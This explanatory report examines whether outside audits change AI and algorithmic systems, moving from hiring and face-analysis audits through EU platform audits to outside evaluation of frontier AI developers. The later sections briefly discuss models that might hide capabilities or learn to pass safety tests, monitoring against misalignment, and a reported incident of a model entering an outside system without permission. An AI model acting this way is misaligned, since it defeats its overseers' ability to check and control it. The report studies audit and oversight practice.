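No study seems to have compared hiring in New York before and after the law. Wright and colleagues concluded that null compliance made it impossible to know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, but both sets came after enforcement began. Some of the later reports reused the earlier data, others covered new periods, and few identified the version of the tool. A better ratio in 2024 could therefore reflect a fairer tool, a different group of applicants or a more favorable choice of data.

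The law may have changed what some employers do. One told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its automated tools for jobs in New York. Auditors said clients had started to discuss and document their AI systems. Neither change has an obvious effect on applicants. Human recruiters may be more or less biased than the software they replace, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish impact ratios for the recruiters' decisions.

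A proper test would follow the same employers in New York and elsewhere. Suppose that after July 2023 the ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.82 to 0.88 at companies' New York offices and from 0.82 to 0.87 at their Boston offices. The law's apparent effect would be only 0.01, since most of the improvement would have happened without it. Vendors' records could supply the figures, as pymetrics' records did for Bommasani and colleagues.

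Researchers could also send out fictitious applications, which would capture employers' responses as well as the software's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 such applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Repeating that experiment would allow a comparison with the years before the law, if enough of the original applications were for jobs in New York. Either test could understate the law's effect, because a vendor that fixes its software for New York may well sell the fixed version in Boston too.

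## When have audits led companies to change their AI systems?

Researchers found that the companies named in a 2018 audit of face analysis software greatly reduced their error rates within months, although none had asked to be audited. Nobody has measured whether New York's bias audits changed hiring.

### Gender Shades and the retest

The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out the audit, called Gender Shades. In May 2017 they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Their test photographs showed members of parliament and included a much larger share of darker-skinned people than earlier collections did. All three products misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

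The researchers disclosed the problem much as security experts disclose a software flaw. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 without naming any of them, which gave the companies time to respond before the researchers published the names in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported an August 2018 retest that added Amazon and Kairos to the companies covered in the first audit.

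| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after the researchers sent out their Gender Shades results, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it contributed to them.

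The audit's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. Face analysis was getting better anyway, and Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison because nobody had run the same test on their software in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, it would have fallen by about 19 points without an audit, roughly as much as Microsoft's or IBM's. The researchers also picked Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

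The retest also showed why it helps to have an outsider repeat the measurement. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the guesses to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

A lower error rate on one test doesn't mean that face recognition became fair in general. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST examined 189 algorithms, most of them for matching one face with another. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM's attempt to diversify its data caused a new problem, because the company used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

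In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Those decisions probably affected more people than the software updates did. But they came during mass protests against racism in policing, and the audit was at most one of several causes.

### Cost in place of need

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score (Ragnedda and Ruiu, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, 2026).

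Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 a year on a white patient and $7,000 on an equally sick Black patient who finds it harder to get appointments. Software that ranks patients by predicted spending will put the white patient first, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would pass the software.

When the researchers simulated a correction, Black patients' share of those selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could find the flaw because a hospital that used the software gave them its patients' scores and health records. Nobody could have discovered from the scores alone that the software used cost as a measure of need. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, had needed only the access available to any paying customer.

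The study didn't name the developer, but newspapers soon identified it as Optum. When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they then tried a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This was an unusually constructive response to an audit the developer hadn't commissioned. However, no public follow-up seems to have established how many hospitals switched to a corrected version or whether more Black patients got care.

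Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should ask who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered. The same questions apply to the bank's agent. If the software company had trained it to end conversations quickly, tests could confirm that it does so very reliably, while some customers whose money was stolen give up.

### Which auditors got results?

These two audits are famous partly because companies responded to them, so they don't show how often audits work. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed a wider range of audits in *AI auditing*, using 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examples from law firms, consultancies, journalists, campaign groups and government bodies. For each group, they recorded what the auditors examined, how they examined it and what changed as a direct result. They defined impact broadly, including even press coverage of an overlooked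 harm.

Even so, it was often unclear whether an academic audit had changed anything. Many of the papers measured a problem but didn't call for anyone to fix it. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, only 14% of abstracts mentioned accountability.

Journalists had the most effect. Their investigations led to the end of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants, and contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. Campaigners and lawyers also won clear victories, often in court. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal campaign group Foxglove helped to reverse the use of an algorithm to grade school-leavers' A levels.

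Birhane and colleagues examined three consultancies, ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, and found little public evidence of what their audits had changed. Much of this work is confidential, so the consultancies may have fixed many faults that outsiders never heard about.

Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when they named a specific system, made a precise demand and reached people with the power to act, such as regulators. Working with the people the system had harmed also helped. It mattered less whether the auditor had a contract with the company or whether the audit came before or after release. In our example, the software company would find it much harder to ignore "The agent missed 27 of 600 fraud reports in Polish, and we will repeat the test in September" than "the agent has language problems".

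This evidence is limited because Birhane and colleagues chose well-known organisations as their examples outside academia and didn't calculate a success rate for any group. Journalists also tend to start with a tip that something is wrong, while hired auditors examine whatever the client submits. Journalists would therefore find more scandals even if both groups were equally skilled.

### When the company pays

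HireVue stopped analysing job applicants' faces, a change sometimes credited to an audit by ORCAA. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had already filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue had defined the audit's scope, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues also said the audit was too general to support a specific demand. The complaint therefore deserves at least part of the credit for the change, and perhaps most of it.

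Pymetrics, whose hiring games New York employers could have used, went further by paying computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine its source code. The researchers published their findings. They mainly checked whether the company tested its models against the four-fifths rule before using them, and confirmed that it did. Company records later showed that the models fell short of that rule for many positions. The researchers could still have been right about the procedure, because a model can pass a test before launch and then produce unequal results among the people who actually apply.

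Singapore tried commissioned testing on a larger scale. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the country's technology regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pilot was useful for learning how to test real applications, and its published lessons included a warning that suitable test data rarely exists in advance. The organisers don't seem to have published error rates from before and after the tests. All the participants were volunteers, so even a large improvement might be weak evidence of how testing would affect companies that don't want to know about their systems' faults.

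### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The biggest experiment with compulsory audits is in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The audits cover much more than AI, but they include the recommender systems that choose which posts and videos people see.

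The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Anything short of a positive conclusion should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a timeframe for carrying them out, as Google notes in its reply to its second audit. The company must then publish a reply and justify any refusal to follow the recommendations. The European Commission enforces the law and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

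EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 reports were negative overall, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion.

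These figures suggest that auditors are willing to criticise clients who pay them. A platform can receive a negative overall opinion for failing a few minor duties, though, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 11% of these were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. The changes varied a great deal:

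| Duty | Negative, first round | Negative, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Explain recommender systems and offer choices | 13–25% | 0% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Process reports of illegal content properly | 36% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly about decisions on their reports | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |

Some of this must reflect real repairs, since auditors found features that they had reported missing the year before. But the second round included four platforms that weren't in the first, and KPMG, one of the auditors, saw only limited evidence that fixes to the handling of illegal content would last.

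The overall percentages also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor reaches negative conclusions on 11 of 100 duties one year, then reaches no conclusion on five of those 11 the next. The negative share falls from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95) even if the platform has fixed nothing.

The campaign groups Liberties and EPD saw less progress than KPMG did. Their review of the platforms' own risk reports on elections and public debate, *From First to Second Iteration*, found no substantive change between the two rounds. Both assessments can be true, because a platform can document its risks better without reducing them.

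### What did the auditors test?

The auditors used ISAE 3000, the standard the accounting firm followed for the bank's agent, but they often tested less than that firm did. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty was to give users control over their recommendations. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing a setting. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period.

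TikTok received the worst conclusion of the four. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to reach negative conclusions, while claims with little support passed in other audits. TikTok may have had the most candid auditor rather than the worst controls, so comparing the published conclusions could easily mislead readers. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential ones may describe more thorough work.

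The law also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. EY accepted Meta's definition, which uses the age the user states. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 would not count as a minor.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes this as part of a pattern. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, so it mostly used the text of the Act and Meta's own definitions as its criteria. In its report on YouTube, EY expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

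The reports did make some of those definitions public for the first time. Readers learned, for example, that Facebook considers 72 hours timely for telling people the result of a complaint. Regulators and campaigners can now argue that this is too slow.

### Did regulators find what auditors missed?

In the cases that have come to light, the auditors had mostly declined to reach a conclusion. In the first round, EY withheld its opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's duties. Holznagel could find no legal basis for withholding these opinions. The auditors' decision left the public without an independent opinion on the duties that worried the regulator most.

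The Commission later obtained changes in several of those areas. By the end of November 2026 it had accepted Meta's promises to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. EY had reached no conclusion on several of these duties. TikTok agreed to build a better public archive of its advertisements, and KPMG had given no opinion on that subject either.

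On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission considered that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding, but if it stands, three years of compulsory audits did little to stop a serious and fairly obvious harm.

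The best example of a problem an auditor missed is one that campaign groups had complained about. The Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that don't depend on profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered this option but didn't keep the user's choice, which anyone could have discovered by choosing it, closing the app and opening it again. Holznagel found no criticism of this in EY's reports. After the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to keep Dutch users' choices.

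### A duty to reply isn't a duty to repair

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to give a platform negative conclusions on how it managed the wider risks to society. It did so even though the Commission was already investigating X. FTI found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the Commission might later disagree with them. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for changing firms, and a change of auditor can protect independence. But as a result of the change, KPMG counted no negative conclusions on X's individual duties in the second round. Albert worries that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

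In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because its advertisement archive lacked essential data. At the time, the Commission was still investigating how X managed risks.

Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor but ignored part of its advice. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. The company met its duty to explain itself, but children's access to the site presumably changed little.

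### Which conditions went with change?

| Audit | Result public, company named? | Access | Must the company respond? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Yes | Same as any customer | No | Large fall in errors on the same test |
| Health-care algorithm | Public, but the study didn't name the company | Records from a hospital | No | A corrected version; wider use unclear |
| HireVue | Partly | As the company allowed | No, but a regulator had received a complaint | No more face analysis |
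| Pymetrics | Yes | Source code | No | Little that outsiders can see |
| Singapore pilot | Partly | As participants allowed | No | Not measured |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Broad legal right | Yes, with fines for breaches of the Act | Some duties improved, others got worse |

No condition was present every time a company changed its system, and six cases are too few to separate the conditions' effects. Publicity seems to have helped most when it came with a number that outsiders could re-measure. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii could each see the others in the same table, and a customer who cared about errors could switch. Facebook's users have fewer alternatives, and a conclusion such as "positive with comments" gives them little to compare.

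Good access, such as access to the hospital's records, made deeper findings possible but didn't guarantee them. The Digital Services Act gives auditors a legal right to far more information than Buolamwini and Gebru had, yet several auditors chose not to judge the algorithms at all.

A regulator can force a company to act when publicity doesn't, and Meta's and TikTok's promises followed investigations by the Commission. But the investigations also led auditors to withhold their opinions. The Commission could prevent this by stating that an open investigation doesn't excuse auditors from assessing whether a company met a duty.

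Solarova and colleagues suggest adding the kind of test that made Gender Shades effective. An auditor would create accounts that simulate teenagers scrolling and record which advertisements appear. If the auditor published the rate for each platform and repeated the test a year later, readers could see whether anything had changed.

The Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU, and it must comply by the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). ChatGPT has not yet been audited under the Act.

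## What has outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers achieved?

Outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers has so far changed documents, procedures and what the public knows, but no outside audit seems to have clearly led one of these companies to delay or withdraw a model. Outside examiners usually ask whether the models could cause a catastrophe and whether the developer would notice in time. ChatGPT's first audit under the Digital Services Act will instead examine the service's effects on people in Europe.

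### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements call SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among them.

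The accord says that companies training and deploying the most capable models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
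3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the findings.

At the company that sells the bank its agent, the first layer would include the hold on large refunds, and the second would be an employee who notices that somebody switched the hold off in March. The accounting firm would be the third and the directors the fourth. The board committee is a sensible addition because many audits fail when nobody with power reads them. But all the findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything.

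The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

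The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

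The order of these steps is odd, because an auditor hired in December may have no criteria until the end of January. The company being audited will write those criteria. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An outsider who monitors models every day is part of the company's controls, and so would be a poor choice to judge whether they work.

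### Who counts as an auditor?

Desai, the Schellman chief executive, says the accord doesn't settle who is independent or define who is qualified. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise, and truthfully announce on 31 December that they had hired an external auditor, after reviews of very different rigour. One might give a team of specialists months with its internal records, while the other pays a consultancy to read its policies for a week.

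Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and somebody to check the assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. A-LIGN, which also sells audits, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). It is open about its interest, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both firms have an interest, but anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing.

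The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Auditors need claims they can check, but developers don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

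Better-qualified auditors wouldn't solve that problem. An accountant can verify that an agent passed 99.5% of fraud reports to a human because everyone can agree on what a fraud report is. If Cotra is right, the most useful thing outsiders can do for now is publish the evidence, so that other researchers can argue over it and eventually agree on criteria.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

At least one signatory already had outside evaluators before the December deadlines. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)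 reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

Anthropic mentioned the accord in its announcement, but the accord may not have caused the change. Earlier in September, before anyone had signed the accord, Amodei had promised to bring in embedded evaluators.

Anthropic justifies outside evaluation by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish a reasoned conclusion, much as auditors do with a company's accounts.

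METR used its new access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, even though Amodei has called for a slowdown. A company would be unlikely to advertise this finding, which is some evidence of METR's independence.

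But readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence it had to leave out. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that experts with all the evidence were unsure about.

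Some critics don't think METR is independent enough to hold Anthropic to account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak in one respect, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

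Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which include no veto and so address part of the criticism. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, still sees open questions about independence and transparency. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day can learn far more than visitors, but they may also start to share the staff's assumptions.

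### What did METR's October review add?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was low, using a chain of claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from the company.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about would do little harm.
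- Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that shows up everywhere in a model's behaviour, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from several of the remaining kinds.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes the review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers had agreed to do it before Anthropic widened METR's access. They relied solely on the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version but was still Anthropic's own account of its case.

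Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards and training were much smaller reasons for their view. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

When a review concludes that an AI model is safe, the reason matters as much as the conclusion. A bank might be safe from theft by its staff because they are honest, because its controls would catch a thief, or because none of them knows how to move the money. The third reason stops applying as soon as the bank hires someone who does. Similarly, if today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, finding them safe is little evidence that next year's models will be.

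METR's agreement on its own is also fairly weak evidence. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk was high, and reviewers always agree when it was low. If reviewers would notice a high risk 90% of the time, their agreement should cut that chance to about 1%. If they would notice it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. These figures are invented, but the second case is closer to what reviewers describe when they doubt that the methods would reveal a high risk.

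The review was more useful for informing readers about the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody outside the company could have worked this out from the published report, and a company has little reason to volunteer it.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. It suggested changes, and METR made minor ones to the wording and methodology without altering its conclusions. Anthropic announced wider access for METR five days before the criticism was published, so that decision can't have been a response to its publication.

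METR had reached a similar verdict in a May review (METR, 2026) of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based the argument partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the company on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

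With more access, METR disagreed about something more important. In November, using extensive private data, it published a second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different dangers, so comparing them can't show how much difference the access made.

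### How deep do today's assessments go?

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to show readers how much an auditor had to rely on the company being audited. Three of the people who wrote the proposal work at METR, which does this kind of auditing.

| Level | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the suggested minimum for the most capable AI |
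| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something | No deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

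Auditors' access can include the model's internal workings, how the company trained the model and divides up its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show some material only to a few auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Evaluators already get some access to AI developers' internal information and models. For METR's 2025 pilot review, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a larger trial early in 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produce as they work through a problem.

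On this scale, the October review looks like level 1 at most, since it relied on a single document from the company. The November work has some features of level 2, but it focused on one kind of risk, while level 2 calls for a broader look at the company. A signatory of the accord could hire an auditor who works at either level, or below both, because the accord doesn't mention how deep an audit should go.

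Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harm such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would check their work and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

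### State laws and federal drafts

Lawmakers have started to settle some of the questions that the accord leaves open.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Requires annual independent audits of developers of the most capable models, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in 2026 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for verification organisations |
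| California AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone else from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | Orders a study of how to license auditors; a bill could follow in early 2027 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft, 2 June 2026 | Would have licensed organisations audit developers and judge whether they control catastrophic risk adequately |

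The details of the state laws come from the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigned for such laws and advised legislators on several of them, so its optimism about their effects deserves some caution. Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to have an audit. California is deciding who may do audits and how, while Virginia is still deciding whether to license anyone to do them.

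The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the federal draft from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $50 million the year before. Licensed auditors would check whether a company complies with the law and judge whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

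That question is hard for an auditor to answer. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills ten million people, the expected loss is ten lives a year. If the model also speeds up medical research that saves 50 lives a year, it passes. But if the true chance of an attack is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the model fails. Nobody can currently distinguish between those two probabilities, so two honest auditors could easily disagree. That would make it difficult to meet the IAASB's test for criteria, which is that different assurers should reach reasonably consistent results.

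Under the draft, a catastrophe means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. A bank's agent that misses fraud reports from Polish customers would fall far below either threshold.

The draft would also "federalise" state laws on developing AI models, so it could displace the audits in Illinois. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on the same day (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that the bill would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing.

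### Protection in exchange for a certificate

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, published two pieces on these proposals on 15 September. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. The piece gives New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change much.

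The second danger is greatest where a law gives certified companies legal protection. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion in damages, an expected cost of $50 million. A repair that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would be worth making, because it would save an expected $25 million. If a certificate blocks 80% of claims, the developer's expected cost falls to $10 million and the same repair saves only $5 million, so the developer no longer has a financial reason to make it.

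An accident would then be as likely as before, but people harmed by the model could recover much less in damages. A certifier could prevent this by requiring the repair before it grants the certificate. The public would therefore depend on the certifier, rather than on lawsuits, to get the repair made, and a company choosing among certifiers would have an obvious reason to pick one that didn't require it.

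There is a reasonable argument for some protection, because companies may not let auditors look closely if every finding could end up in court. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established good practice, and want to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

### New paperwork or safer models?

Most of the changes that outsiders can trace are in documents. More accurate documents help readers but don't change the models they describe. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company sent a second version three weeks after the first. METR (2026) reviewed both and expected the public version to change accordingly. It expected a similar revision after its May review.

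Some procedures have changed too. Anthropic has given evaluators more access, and the accord's signatories have promised to use auditors and internal teams. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after another outside review in 2026.

Preparing for a review can also reveal problems before the reviewer sees anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling records for METR when it found material that its own search had missed. That material led it to a fourth incident in which a model got into an outside system without permission.

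No one seems to have published measurements, like those Gender Shades provided for face analysis, of how a leading developer's model behaved before and after an outside review. Better monitoring may well still lead to safer models later.

Release and training decisions have changed for other reasons. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to remove them from public access. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved.

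The timing of METR's reviews made it almost impossible for them to affect a release. The November review of the August report covered models from 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Brundage and colleagues propose that each major release or serious incident trigger its own review, alongside slower checks of how the company is run and automated monitoring in between. Such a review could stop a bad release only if the company waited for the result, which the accord doesn't require.

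## What do other industries show about audits and results?

Researchers have measured the effects of outside examinations more thoroughly in factories, hospitals and other workplaces than in AI. They counted deaths and injuries and sampled waste water. In a few cases, a lottery determined who got which kind of examination, which removes the selection effect because the two groups differ only by chance.

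### Who hired the pollution auditors?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the most informative of these experiments. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to change how factories got their auditors.

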